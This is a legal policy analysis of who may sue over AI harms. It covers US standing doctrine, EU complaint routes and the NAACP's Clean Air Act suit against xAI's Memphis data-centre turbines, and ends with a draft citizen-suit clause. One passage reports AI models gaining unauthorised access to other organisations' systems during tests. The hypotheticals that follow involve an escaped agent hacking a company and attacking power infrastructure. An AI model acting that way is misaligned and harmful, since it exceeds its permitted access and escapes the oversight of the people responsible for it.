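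The Court held that such "some day" intentions do not make an injury imminent. The Endangered Species Act let "any person" sue, but that was not enough, because a person whose only complaint is that the government is breaking the law has no personal stake in the case. The majority added that enforcing the law for the public is the president's job. The Court also said that standing is much harder to show when the plaintiff objects to how the government regulates someone else. A person who sues a developer can therefore show standing more easily than one who sues an agency for failing to regulate the developer.

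Eight years later, the U.S. Supreme Court took a broader view of standing in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000). A company had repeatedly discharged more mercury into a South Carolina river than its permit allowed, and neighbours said they would have fished or swum there if not for the pollution. The trial judge had found no proof of harm to the environment, but the Court held that the neighbours had standing because their reasonable concerns about the discharges affected how they used the river.

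The penalties went to the US Treasury, not to the neighbours. The US Supreme Court held that such penalties can still redress a citizen's injury because they encourage the defendant to stop its violations and deter it from committing new ones. The Congressional Research Service's *The Pendulum Swings Back* notes that the neighbours kept their standing even though the company had come into compliance before the trial court ruled.

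The background to *Laidlaw* also shows why outsiders may want their own right to sue. The Federalist Society's *Standing on the Shoulders of SCRAP* recounts that the company, facing a citizen suit, asked state officials to sue it first. The company's lawyers drafted the state's complaint, and the state settled for $100,000. The federal court let the citizens' case go ahead anyway and later imposed a penalty of $405,800.

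The *Laidlaw* rule does not cover violations that ended before the suit was filed. In *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), a manufacturer had failed for years to file reports on its hazardous chemicals, then filed them all after a citizens' group gave notice that it would sue. The Court found that the group had no standing, because penalties for past violations would not remedy any harm to it. A frontier developer could defeat a citizen suit in the same way, by filing an overdue safety report after receiving notice.

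*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) concerned a harm that everyone shares. The Environmental Protection Agency had refused to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, and Massachusetts argued that rising seas were submerging its coast. The Court held, five to four, that a widely shared harm can still be concrete, and that a plaintiff can have standing even if a ruling would slow the damage only a little. But Massachusetts had two advantages that most plaintiffs lack: the majority gave it special consideration as a state, and Congress had expressly allowed challenges of this kind.

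The Court became stricter about future harm in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups feared that a new surveillance law would let the government intercept their calls with people abroad. The Court required a "certainly impending" injury and listed five things that would all have to happen before the plaintiffs were harmed. The government would have to target the plaintiffs' contacts, use this law to do so, get a special court's approval, succeed in the interception, and catch the plaintiffs' own conversations. If each step had an 80 percent chance, all five together would have a 33 percent chance.

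Some of these plaintiffs had paid for flights to meet contacts in person. The Court refused to count that expense, because otherwise anyone could gain standing by spending money in response to a fear. It acknowledged in a footnote that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead of near certainty, and lower courts have argued about the difference ever since.

In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), a man alleged that a website that sells profiles of people had wrongly described him as married, wealthy and highly educated. A federal statute let him sue over inaccurate reports. The Court held that a "bare procedural violation" is not a concrete harm. The Congressional Research Service explains that an intangible harm can still be concrete if it closely resembles one that courts have traditionally recognised. The legislature's judgement also carries weight.

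In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Court applied that reasoning to a class of 8,185 people. The credit agency TransUnion had marked them as possible matches for a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. It had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses, and those people had standing because showing a false label to others is much like defamation. The other 6,332 had the same false label in their files, but SCOTUSblog reports that TransUnion had sent their information to nobody in the period at issue. The Court held that they had suffered no concrete harm.

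The 6,332 also argued that they had been at risk. The Court answered that people can't sue for damages over a risk that never materialised unless the risk itself separately harmed them, though they can seek an injunction against a risk that is sufficiently imminent and substantial. By that logic, a developer whose model nearly caused a disaster would owe no damages in federal court to the people it had only endangered.

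### Why catastrophic AI risk is the hard case

A catastrophe caused by AI would be a future event of unknown probability that threatens nearly everyone. Each of these features makes standing harder to show, and all three were obstacles in *Hunt v. OpenAI*.

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate who represented himself, asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii in May 2025 to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company could show that it had adequate safeguards. He made five claims under state law, including public nuisance and defective design. The court dismissed the suit that September for lack of standing (*Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc.*, 2025).

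The judge emphasised the complaint's wording that jobs "could face" disruption and that AI systems "may misappropriate" Hawaiian culture, and found that these were possibilities rather than impending injuries. Hunt had not shown that any of them would affect him differently from other residents, and his expertise and years of advocacy did not give him a personal stake. It was also unclear what an order against OpenAI would fix, since its competitors' similar systems would remain available in Hawaii. Hunt cited *Massachusetts v. EPA*, but the judge replied that no statute had given Hunt a right to bring this kind of challenge.

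The judge let the Hawaii plaintiff amend most of his claims, and Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025) reports that OpenAI then repeated its objections. A federal judge in California had been blunter in *Cousart v. OpenAI* in 2024, telling plaintiffs worried about AI's risks to humanity that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

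Courts also deny standing to plaintiffs who are not AI sceptics. In April 2026 another judge in Hawaii held that the United States government itself lacked standing to stop the state from suing fossil fuel companies. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Hawaii* (2026), the government was predicting the outcome of a lawsuit that nobody had yet filed.

The test can miss a large risk because a court looks at the plaintiff's own injury, not the total harm. Suppose an AI system has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 100,000 of 330 million Americans. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, but the average American's risk of dying in such a disaster is only about three in a million each year.

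A large organisation can sometimes add up its members' risks to establish standing. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington let the Natural Resources Defense Council challenge a rule on methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. An expert had estimated each person's lifetime risk of getting skin cancer as a result at about one in 200,000, so two to four of the group's nearly half a million members would be expected to get it. In the AI example, an organisation of that size could expect about 1.5 deaths a year among its members.

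The comparison makes the AI case look stronger than it is. Methyl bromide would have caused a small, steady number of cancers, which scientists could estimate from the known effects of ultraviolet light. In any one year, the AI disaster would kill about 150 members or, far more probably, none. The 1 percent figure is also a guess. A year later, the same appeals court grew wary of claims based on increased risk, and *Clapper* has since made such claims even harder to establish.

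The incidents of 2026 have made some AI harms less speculative than they were when Hunt sued. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* notes that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, and that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May. These cases make it hard to argue that an escaped agent is imaginary. But a plaintiff who wants an injunction has to show that he or she will probably be the next victim, and the cases are weaker evidence of that.

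### Information as an injury

A plaintiff who can't prove a future catastrophe may be able to prove *informational injury*, which is the harm of not receiving information, such as a missing document, that the law entitles a person to have.

In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), voters wanted the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a lobbying organisation, to disclose its donors and spending. The Federal Election Commission had decided that the organisation wasn't a political committee and so had no duty to disclose. The Supreme Court held that the voters had standing to challenge that decision. The information would have helped them judge candidates, so being denied it was a concrete loss, even though millions of others lacked it too.

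Mank's *The Supreme Court Acknowledges Congress' Authority to Confer Informational Standing in Spokeo* points out that *Spokeo* reaffirmed *Akins*, which some commentators had expected the Court to overrule. *TransUnion* then narrowed *Akins*. The class members in that case also complained that the company had sent them legally required information in the wrong format. Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021) describes how the Court distinguished *Akins* and required some adverse effect from the missing information.

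It is unclear how far that requirement extends. Chemerinsky (2021), in *What's Standing After TransUnion*, found no case in which a federal court had questioned a person's standing to challenge a refused freedom-of-information request, and requesters don't have to say why they want the records. If a right to information alone is still enough for standing in those cases, a similar right to a developer's safety framework might be enough too.

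Standing also depends on the purpose of the disclosure law. In 2017 the appeals court in Washington denied standing to a privacy group that wanted a presidential commission to publish a privacy assessment before collecting voters' data. The court held that the law requiring the assessment was meant to protect the people whose data the government collected, and that the group was not one of them.

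These rulings fit a duty to publish a safety framework better than they fit most other duties in frontier AI law. A framework is meant for the public, so its absence harms anyone who would have used it. Plaintiffs also don't need a forecast to show that a company hasn't published one. The drafters of a new law could help future plaintiffs by stating that the law's purpose is to let the public judge a developer's safety practices, and by giving anyone the right to demand the framework.

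Incident reports are a worse basis for a suit. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the public receives only a yearly aggregate of the reports filed under SB 53. Because members of the public have no right to the individual reports, not receiving them is not a legal injury.

A court could also remove the right to information, and with it the informational injury, by striking down a duty to publish on free speech grounds. xAI is challenging California's training-data law and wants the appeal judges to apply strict scrutiny, the toughest free speech test, instead of the intermediate test the lower court used, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

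### State courts

Article III binds only federal courts, so each state decides whom its own courts will hear. Hunt argued that Hawaii's highest court accepts expertise and long involvement in an issue as a basis for standing. The federal judge answered that anyone who sues in federal court must meet the stricter federal standard. Hunt might have been granted standing if he had filed his state-law claims in a state court, although the claims themselves could still have failed.

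A developer can often move such a case to federal court, because the company and the plaintiff usually come from different states. But if the plaintiff lacks federal standing, the federal court has no power over the case and must send it back to state court rather than dismiss it.

Who can sue depends heavily on a statute's wording, as California and Illinois show. California's Unfair Competition Law, on which the state's suit against OpenAI relies, once let anyone sue on behalf of the public. Some lawyers used it to demand settlements from small businesses over trivial breaches, and in 2004 voters approved Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have suffered an injury in fact and "lost money or property" because of the unfair practice. The Attorney General doesn't have to show either.

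The loss can be small. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court held that people who wouldn't have bought a lock without its false "Made in U.S.A." label had lost money, even though the locks worked. A subscriber who paid $20 for a month of a chatbot because of a false claim about its safety could use the same argument. It wouldn't help someone who used the free version, or someone who never used the chatbot but lived next to a power plant that its agents attacked.

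Illinois took the opposite approach in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019). A theme park had taken a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for a season pass without the written notice and consent that the state's biometric privacy law requires. The park argued that nobody had misused the print. The law lets any "aggrieved" person sue, and the Illinois Supreme Court held that a person whose rights under the law have been violated is aggrieved even without further harm. In federal court, the boy would have had to show a concrete injury under *Spokeo*.

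*Rosenbach* shows that a state legislature could let residents enforce a frontier AI law in state court without proving damage, though it doesn't open Illinois's own frontier AI law to private suits.

### The European Union

In Europe the rules depend on whether the claimant is suing an EU institution or a company.

A private person who wants the EU's courts to annul a decision addressed to someone else must normally meet the *Plaumann* test. The test is named after a German fruit importer that challenged the Commission's refusal to let Germany cut its duty on clementines. The Court of Justice ruled in 1963 that the decision had to affect the company because of attributes or circumstances that set it apart from everyone else, and Plaumann lost because anyone could import clementines.

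The test makes it even harder to sue over shared risks than the American one does. In *Carvalho* (2021), families from Europe, Kenya and Fiji argued that the EU's climate targets were too weak to protect them. The court accepted that climate change might affect each person differently, but held that this did not set any of them apart enough to sue. Under this reasoning, people are less likely to be able to challenge a decision when it endangers many others too. The EU has since made challenges easier for environmental groups, which can ask an institution to review its own acts and then go to court over the answer, but there is no equivalent procedure for AI.

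The AI Act adds two complaint procedures, and a separate directive allows collective suits against companies:

| Route | Who can use it | What they must show | What they can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annulment of an EU decision | Anyone | Direct and individual concern, with few exceptions | The decision is void |
| Complaint under Article 85 | Anyone | Grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act | A market surveillance authority takes the complaint into account |
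| Complaint under Article 89 | Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model | A reasoned account of the facts and the provisions breached | The AI Office receives the complaint but need not open a case |
| Representative action | Consumer bodies that a member state has approved | A breach that harms or may harm consumers' collective interests | An injunction, or redress for consumers who suffered a loss |

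Article 85 is narrower than it sounds, because complaints under it go to market surveillance authorities. These mainly police AI systems, the finished products, while the Commission enforces the rules on the models inside them. If the Commission ignores a company's complaint under Article 89, the company will struggle to force a decision, because a suit over a failure to act requires a similar individual concern.

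A representative action is more promising because it bypasses the Commission. A provision of the AI Act put it on the list of laws that consumer bodies may enforce this way. To get an injunction, the body doesn't have to prove that any consumer lost money or that the company was careless, and it can sue over a breach that only "may" harm consumers. In that respect, its task is easier than that of any private plaintiff in an American federal court.

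### Four plaintiffs

Suppose a developer's agent escapes during a test and breaks into the server of a small software company, which spends $3 million on repairs. The company has standing to seek damages in federal court because its loss is concrete, the developer's test caused it, and money would make up for it. It could sue for negligence, the kind of tort suit that Lawfare examines as a way to make frontier developers take more care. The federal computer crime statute also allows civil suits over losses of at least $5,000, but it mostly requires intentional access, and the developer would argue that it never intended any.

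An injunction against further tests is less certain. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man whom police had choked could sue for damages but couldn't get an order against chokeholds, because he couldn't show that they would probably choke him again. The company would likewise need evidence that it will probably be harmed again, for example that the agent still holds the company's passwords or has returned twice. The company may also prefer not to sue if it buys computing power or AI models from the developer.

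**A resident who fears a future attack.** A woman in Sacramento reads about these incidents and fears that an agent will shut down her city's power supply. She would lose in federal court for the same reasons as Hunt. *Laidlaw* helps her less than it seems to, because the neighbours in that case feared the effects of mercury already flowing into their river, while she fears an event that may never happen. Buying a generator wouldn't give her standing either, because of *Clapper*, and under California's Unfair Competition Law the purchase would probably count as a precaution rather than as money lost to the developer's unfair practice.

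Her case for standing would be stronger if the danger were specific. If the developer's agents had entered her utility's control system three times in two months and the tests were continuing, she could plausibly claim a substantial risk of harm. A dialysis patient who depends on that power supply would be an even better plaintiff.

**A developer denies a research group a required report.** No current state frontier AI law lets the group sue. Suppose a new federal statute gives any person a right to see each developer's safety framework and to sue for it. If the group compares these frameworks every year and one developer publishes nothing, the group probably has standing under *Akins*. Being unable to include that developer in its comparison is the adverse effect that *TransUnion* requires.

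A group should sue while the framework is still missing and ask for the document itself. If the developer publishes before the suit begins, the court will probably dismiss it under *Steel Co.* The group should also not rely on the money it has spent campaigning for disclosure, because the Supreme Court held in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that an organisation can't gain standing just by spending money.

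In the EU, an approved consumer association can ask a national court for an injunction without finding an injured customer. It might do so if it believes that a developer has released a popular chatbot without assessing the underlying model's systemic risks. The developer will probably argue that only the Commission may enforce the duties of model providers, so a national court can't apply them. That argument is untested and might succeed.

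The association can protect itself by adding a claim under ordinary consumer law, which the same directive also covers. It could claim, for instance, that the developer misled customers about the chatbot's safety. If the association instead sued the Commission for doing nothing, it would almost certainly fail the *Plaumann* test.

### Would looser standing let judges make policy?

If anyone worried about AI could sue, judges would have to decide how safe a model must be on evidence from only two parties, without hearing from other developers, the product's users or voters. In Hunt's suit, one judge would have decided whether OpenAI could operate in a whole state. In *Lujan*, the Supreme Court said that protecting the public interest is a task for Congress and the president, who answer to voters. The Progressive Policy Institute (2025), a Washington think tank, repeats the label "vigilante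 actions" for private suits to enforce AI laws. It objects that for-profit lawyers would bring them and says state officials already have the tools they need.

Critics reply that strict standing leaves only officials to act on harms spread across the whole population. That is tolerable if the officials are independent, but these are also the harms over which a small, rich industry can most easily outlobby the public. The Court recognizes that some violations will go unchallenged. In *Hippocratic Medicine*, it repeated that a plaintiff does not gain standing just because no one else could sue.

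Strict standing rules also favour companies. A developer can nearly always challenge a rule it thinks is too strict, because the rule applies to it directly, but a resident who thinks officials enforce the rule too weakly usually can't sue. For example, xAI could take California to court over its training-data law, while a Californian who wanted the state to enforce that law more strictly would have had great difficulty doing so. Over time, this exposes agencies to more lawsuits for doing too much than for doing too little.

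Strict standing rules can shift power to judges. Jackson & Campbell's *SCOTUS Opinion* reports that three of the dissenters in *TransUnion* called the ruling "a tool of judicial aggrandizement" because it let the Court override Congress's decision about who may sue. In the William & Mary Law Review, Beske adds that a judge who finds no concrete injury also presumes that the plaintiff is not entitled to relief, which is normally a question about the claim itself. *Article III Standing*, by the privacy group EPIC, argues that plaintiffs who relied on statutory rights had almost always met the standing test before *Spokeo* and *TransUnion*.

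Even those dissenters thought Congress's power had limits. According to a commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation, every justice except Clarence Thomas agreed that Congress can't invent injuries. So a more sympathetic Supreme Court would probably still turn away the woman in Sacramento.

The objection that judges would be making policy is much stronger against some suits than others. Hunt wanted a judge to decide what "comprehensive safety measures" are, with no statute as a guide. If a research group sues a developer for not publishing a required framework, the judge has little policy to make, because the legislature has already decided that the developer must publish one. A state legislature that wants outsiders to enforce its AI law can answer most of the objection by defining the duty precisely, and it can avoid the federal standing test by sending the cases to its own courts.

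## Citizen suits and the case against xAI

Since 1970 the Clean Air Act has let "any person" sue a polluter without officials' permission. In a *citizen suit* like this, a private person or group sues to make a violator obey a public law, usually seeking an injunction and penalties paid to the government. The plaintiff must still show the kind of injury that federal courts require.

None of the three state frontier AI laws provides for citizen suits. However, the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, is bringing a citizen suit against xAI, a frontier developer, over the gas turbines that power one of its data centres. The case concerns air permits, not the safety of xAI's models. It matters for AI law because the federal government has tried to end it by claiming a power that could stop other federal citizen suits too.

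### The parts of a Clean Air Act suit

| Part | What the Act provides | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff | Any person may sue | Officials can't block a case by doing nothing |
| Notice | For breaches of emission limits, 60 days' warning to the company, the state and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | The company can comply, or officials can act first |
| Diligent-prosecution bar | No such suit if the EPA or the state has already gone to court and is pursuing its case diligently | The company doesn't face two cases over one violation |
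| Injunction | A court can order the company to comply | It stops the violation |
| Penalties | Up to $124,426 per day for each violation, paid to the US Treasury, except that up to $100,000 may fund environmental projects | They deter violations without enriching the plaintiff |
| Legal fees | A court may make one side pay the other's lawyers and experts | Groups that keep none of the penalty can afford to sue |
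| Federal oversight | The government receives the complaint, may join the case and can review a settlement | Plaintiffs can't quietly trade a public claim for a private benefit |

*The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) describes most of these rules. Under the *Citizen suits* section of the U.S. Code, a plaintiff can sue over a past breach of an emission limit only if there is evidence that the company repeated it.

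The notice and the bar together give officials a choice between acting and letting someone else act. Earthjustice's *Why Trump Is Going After Your Right to Take Polluters to Court* gives a 2025 example under the Clean Water Act, which has a similar citizen suit provision. A Texas group gave notice that it would sue a company over plastic pollution, and the state then investigated and sued the company before the group could file. Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation, chose the example to defend such suits, but it shows how a notice can lead to enforcement without the group going to trial.

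A company can also try to use the bar to protect itself, as the polluter in *Laidlaw* did when its lawyers drafted the state's complaint against it. Whether this works depends on how much diligence a court demands. One federal appeals court has held that the government's case need not be "far-reaching or zealous", so a weak government case may block a stronger citizen suit.

Recovering legal fees makes suits possible but not profitable. A group that spends $2 million on a case with a 60 percent chance of winning and recovering everything still has an expected loss of $800,000. This discourages frivolous suits, but it also discourages groups with little money from bringing many good cases.

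### What such suits have achieved

Citizen suits have been most common under the Clean Water Act, largely because the Act makes companies with discharge permits report their own pollution. These reports are public, so a group can often prove a violation from the company's own figures. Frontier AI laws keep incident reports secret, which would make similar suits much harder.

A citizen suit against a rich company can take many years. Two environmental groups sued ExxonMobil under the Clean Air Act over emissions from its complex in Baytown, Texas. Beveridge & Diamond's *Preparing for Environmental Citizen Suits in the Gulf Coast Region* reports fifteen years of litigation, three interim judgments ranging from nothing to $20 million, and three appeals. The case ended in June 2025, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it and left a penalty of $14.25 million in place. Discounted at 8 percent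 a year, that penalty was worth about $4.5 million when the case began.

Private suits may also change what officials do. *Private citizen suits and public enforcement* (Langpap and Shimshack, 2010) found that citizen suits under the Clean Water Act led officials to monitor less but impose more sanctions. A legislature that adds citizen suits should therefore protect its inspectors' budget, because private plaintiffs can't replace inspections.

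It is harder to establish whether citizen suits reduce pollution. Groups tend to sue when a plant's record is at its worst, and some of those plants would have improved anyway, so comparing pollution before and after a suit can overstate its effect. Counting court victories can understate the effect, because it misses cases like the one in Texas, where the notice alone was enough. A convincing study would compare plants that received a notice with very similar plants that didn't. The ExxonMobil case supports the more modest conclusion that a private group can win a substantial penalty from one of the world's richest companies if it can keep litigating for fifteen years.

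### Turbines without permits

xAI's Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, helps to run its chatbot, Grok. The turbines stand across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. According to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, the complaint says that installation began on 1 August 2025 and that at least 27 turbines were on site by 7 April 2026, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts. The NAACP gave notice on 13 February 2026 and sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech on 14 April, exactly 60 days later. By October there were 69 turbines, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

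The complaint estimates that the original 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) gives the plaintiffs' later estimates as more than 5,000, 400 and 47 tons, respectively. These are estimates of what the plant could emit, not measurements, and no court has yet made findings about them.

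Federal law requires a permit before anyone builds or runs a major source of air pollution. Mississippi's environmental agency told xAI it didn't need one, because the turbines were "mobile" and "temporary". They sit on trailers and were supposed to run for no more than 12 months. The agency later let some run for another five months, because the permanent turbines, which do have permits, were late.

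The NAACP replies that a state agency can't exempt a plant from a federal permit requirement (Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI 'Colossus' Data Center*). It also disputes that the turbines are mobile, since each weighs 200,000 pounds and is more than 100 feet long (Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down* (2026)). The EPA rejected the "mobile" argument in January (Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*), but it has brought no enforcement case.

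Mississippi has a strong economic reason to side with xAI. Governor Tate Reeves wrote to the court in support of the company and mentioned its investment of about $20 billion in the state, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*. The state also argues that the suit threatens its power to regulate its own environment (Hardiman, in *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk's Southaven turbines*). The agency may simply have read its own rules that way, so this doesn't prove regulatory capture. But citizen suits are meant for cases like this one, in which both governments that could have enforced the law had chosen not to.

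The NAACP wants xAI to stop the turbines until it has the permits and pollution controls it needs, and to pay civil penalties. One violation lasting from 1 August 2025 until the day of the suit would carry a maximum penalty of about $32 million. At the Clean Air Act's daily maximum, the penalty for one violation would exceed SB 53's $1 million limit on the ninth day.

On 6 May the NAACP also asked for a *preliminary injunction*, an order that would stop the turbines while the case continues. Judge Debra Brown scheduled a hearing for 24 August but hadn't ruled by the end of October. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports that the company said in August it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger, permitted plant, which could take at least a year. If the court takes that long to rule, an order to stop the turbines will have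 little effect, and the NAACP will depend mainly on penalties.

### The government's claim to a veto

On 15 June the Justice Department asked to join the case as a plaintiff and then dismiss all of it, including the NAACP's claims. The federal government had never intervened in a citizen suit against a private defendant to demand its dismissal, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*. In *Powering Data Centers and the Permitting Problem* (2026), law professor James Coleman calls the move a new and aggressive strategy to protect data centres' electricity supply.

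The department gave national security as its reason. Cameron Stanley, a Defense Department official, declared that a government version of Grok had helped US forces send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the war with Iran. He warned that a shortage of power or computing capacity could weaken such tools. The Harvard programme describes these security concerns as "indefinite".

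The department also argued that the judge should not examine its reasons, which matters more for other companies. If that were right, an administration could end a citizen suit to protect national security, to reward a donor or for no stated reason. A company would only need to win over the federal government, so citizen suits would lose most of their value as a safeguard against capture.

The government argued that it could withdraw the entire case. It reasoned that the Clean Air Act lets it join a citizen suit at any time, and that a party that joins by right has the same status as an original party. It claimed that it could therefore use the federal court rule that lets a plaintiff withdraw a case before the defendant has answered the complaint or asked for summary judgment.

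The last step is the weak one, because a plaintiff can ordinarily withdraw only its own claims. To support it, the department argued that the Act makes officials the main enforcers and gives citizens a supporting role. It relied on *Gwaltney* (1987), in which the Supreme Court said that citizen suits should supplement government enforcement, not replace it. In that passage, the Court was concerned about citizens seeking penalties that the EPA had agreed to forgo after ordering a company to comply. In Southaven, the government had obtained nothing from xAI that a private suit might disrupt.

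Brown rejected the claim on 19 October. She let the government join the case but found no "fairly possible" reading of the Act that would let it end the NAACP's suit. Congress had given officials one way to block a citizen suit, which was to bring their own case and pursue it diligently. She wrote that Congress meant to let people sue even when governments decline to enforce "for whatever reason", and she considered the national-security concerns irrelevant to that question.

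Her reading is persuasive, because the Clean Air Act has no clause letting the government veto a citizen's suit, and Congress has written one into another law. The False Claims Act, which lets private people sue over fraud against the government, expressly allows the government to dismiss their cases. In 1990 Congress also rejected an amendment to the Clean Air Act that would have let the EPA take over and end a citizen's claims for penalties. Brown gave that history little weight, since it showed at most what some members of that Congress believed.

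The government's procedural moves went badly too. The Act gives the right to join the case to the head of the EPA, whom the Justice Department had to add to its motion in July. Kanu and Wittenberg (2026), in *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI*, call the original omission an apparent mistake. In August, Brown told the parties by telephone that she intended to rule against the government, which appealed before she ruled. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas, refused to pause the case.

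On 23 October the government tried again by filing a claim against the NAACP in the same lawsuit. Moltzen (2026) reports in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* that the government asked Brown to declare that the suit "cannot proceed against the objection of the United States".

### The ruling on xAI's defences

xAI had asked separately for dismissal, and on 30 October Brown refused that as well. She held that the NAACP had a right to sue under the Act, that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air plan, and that the citizen suit was constitutional. The ruling on mobile sources removes xAI's main excuse for having no permits. It doesn't establish that xAI broke the law, because a judge who decides a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true, and xAI can still dispute them.

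A party can normally appeal only after the final judgment. *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (Setty, 2026) reports that on 30 November the government asked the court for permission to appeal earlier, arguing that a threshold legal question could decide the whole case. The law firm Arnold & Porter had predicted an appeal that would affect citizen suits well beyond data centres (*Court Rejects Government's Power To Dismiss Citizen Suits*, 2026).

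### The Article II argument

Behind the dispute over the Act's wording lies a constitutional objection to citizen suits. It rests on Article II of the US Constitution, which vests the executive power in the President, and it has three premises:

1. Enforcing federal law, including by seeking penalties for the Treasury, is executive power.
2. A citizen who sues for those penalties exercises that power.
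3. Congress may not place executive power outside the President's control.

xAI concluded that the citizen-suit provision is unconstitutional. The Justice Department drew a narrower conclusion, that courts should read a government veto into the Act so that they don't have to strike the provision down.

Brown accepted the part of the first premise that calls the EPA a main enforcer of the Act, but not the claim that the government therefore keeps complete control of all litigation under it. Private people enforce federal law every day, for example by suing over job discrimination or price-fixing. The department objects to private suits for penalties that go to the public, but not to these suits, because their plaintiffs seek a remedy for their own losses.

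The case depends on the second premise. Brown rejected it because citizen plaintiffs sue on their own behalf and in their own name, and because the penalties redress the harm they suffered. Her last reason relies on *Laidlaw*, which accepted that penalties can redress plaintiffs' harm by deterring violations. A critic can fairly answer that the plaintiffs never receive the money, and that a penalty set to punish a company may far exceed their harm. Justice Antonin Scalia made a similar objection in his *Laidlaw* dissent, calling such a plaintiff a "self-appointed mini-EPA".

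If citizens don't exercise executive power, the third premise doesn't apply to them. Brown said she didn't share the government's "serious constitutional doubts". The President also keeps some control, since officials get notice, can bring their own case and can tell the judge what they think. The department replies that this isn't enough, because if officials can stop a citizen only by prosecuting, they can no longer decide that nobody should prosecute. But officials can still choose not to bring a case themselves, and the Act only prevents them from making that choice for an injured neighbour.

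The two sides also disagree about history. The department says there is no evidence from the country's founding of citizens suing for penalties that go only to the government. In an earlier round of the ExxonMobil case, Judge Gregg Costa of the Fifth Circuit traced the citizen suit to older English law, under which private people could enforce laws on the government's behalf. The NAACP also relies on such precedents (MLex's *NAACP defends US case against xAI over air pollution* (2026)), but they are of limited help to it because a person who acts on the government's behalf sounds a lot like someone exercising executive power.

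An appeal would be hard to predict. When the full Fifth Circuit considered the ExxonMobil case, eight of the seventeen judges joined an opinion warning that citizen suits could usurp the executive's role in prosecution. Seven saw no Article II problem, partly because the federal government supported that suit, but the government opposes the suit against xAI.

| A higher court might | Effect on the NAACP's suit | Effect on other federal citizen suits |
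|---|---|---|
| Agree with Brown | It continues | None; Congress could copy the model for AI |
| Read a veto into the Act | The government can end it | Suits under similarly worded laws become vulnerable |
| Reject only the penalties | It continues, for an injunction | They lose much of their power to deter |
| Strike down the whole provision | It ends | Most would probably face the same challenge |

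According to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, nearly every major federal environmental statute has a citizen-suit provision, so the last outcome would be by far the most drastic. A court with doubts might prefer one of the middle two. Rejecting only the penalties would fit the Justice Department's distinction between public penalties and personal remedies, although the department argues that the request for an injunction can't save the NAACP's suit.

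### A draft citizen suit for frontier AI

A legislature could adapt the Clean Air Act model to frontier developers with these clauses:

1. **Plaintiffs.** Any resident of the state, or any non-profit group with members there, may sue a large frontier developer in state court.
2. **Breaches.** The suit must concern a specific duty on a list in the statute, and one past breach is enough.
3. **Notice.** The plaintiff warns the developer and the attorney general 30 days before suing.
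4. **Official priority.** The attorney general can block the suit by filing a case over the same breach within those 30 days and pursuing it diligently. The plaintiff may join that case and object to a settlement.
5. **Remedies.** The court can order the developer to perform the duty and impose a daily penalty, paid to the state.
6. **Legal fees.** A developer that loses pays the plaintiff's reasonable costs. A plaintiff pays the developer's costs only for a suit brought in bad faith.

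The shorter notice period reflects how quickly developers release models. The second clause allows suits over a single past breach because many AI incidents happen only once. If the clause copied the Clean Air Act's wording, a developer could skip one crucial test and avoid any suit because it had not repeated the breach.

**Judging a breach without judging a model**

In the xAI case, Brown has to decide whether the law required a permit and whether xAI had one, not how much formaldehyde is safe. An AI statute should give judges the same kind of question to decide.

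| Alleged breach | What the court must decide | Suitable for a citizen suit? |
|---|---|---|
| No published safety framework | Whether it exists and covers the required topics | Yes |
| No yearly audit | Whether an independent auditor carried one out | Yes |
| A promised test never took place | What the developer promised and what it did | Yes, if the promise is specific |
| A late incident report | When the developer learned of the incident, and whether it met the legal definition | Sometimes, because the evidence is mostly secret |
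| A misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Whether the statement was false, reasonable and honest | Sometimes, with expert evidence |
| A framework that is too weak | How much risk is acceptable | No |
| A model too dangerous to release | How much risk is acceptable | No |

Developers can dispute the meaning of even simple duties. xAI and the NAACP have argued for months over the word "mobile", and a developer would probably claim that its latest release was an update, not a new model. The statute should therefore define such terms by something measurable. For example, it could define a new model by the amount of additional training.

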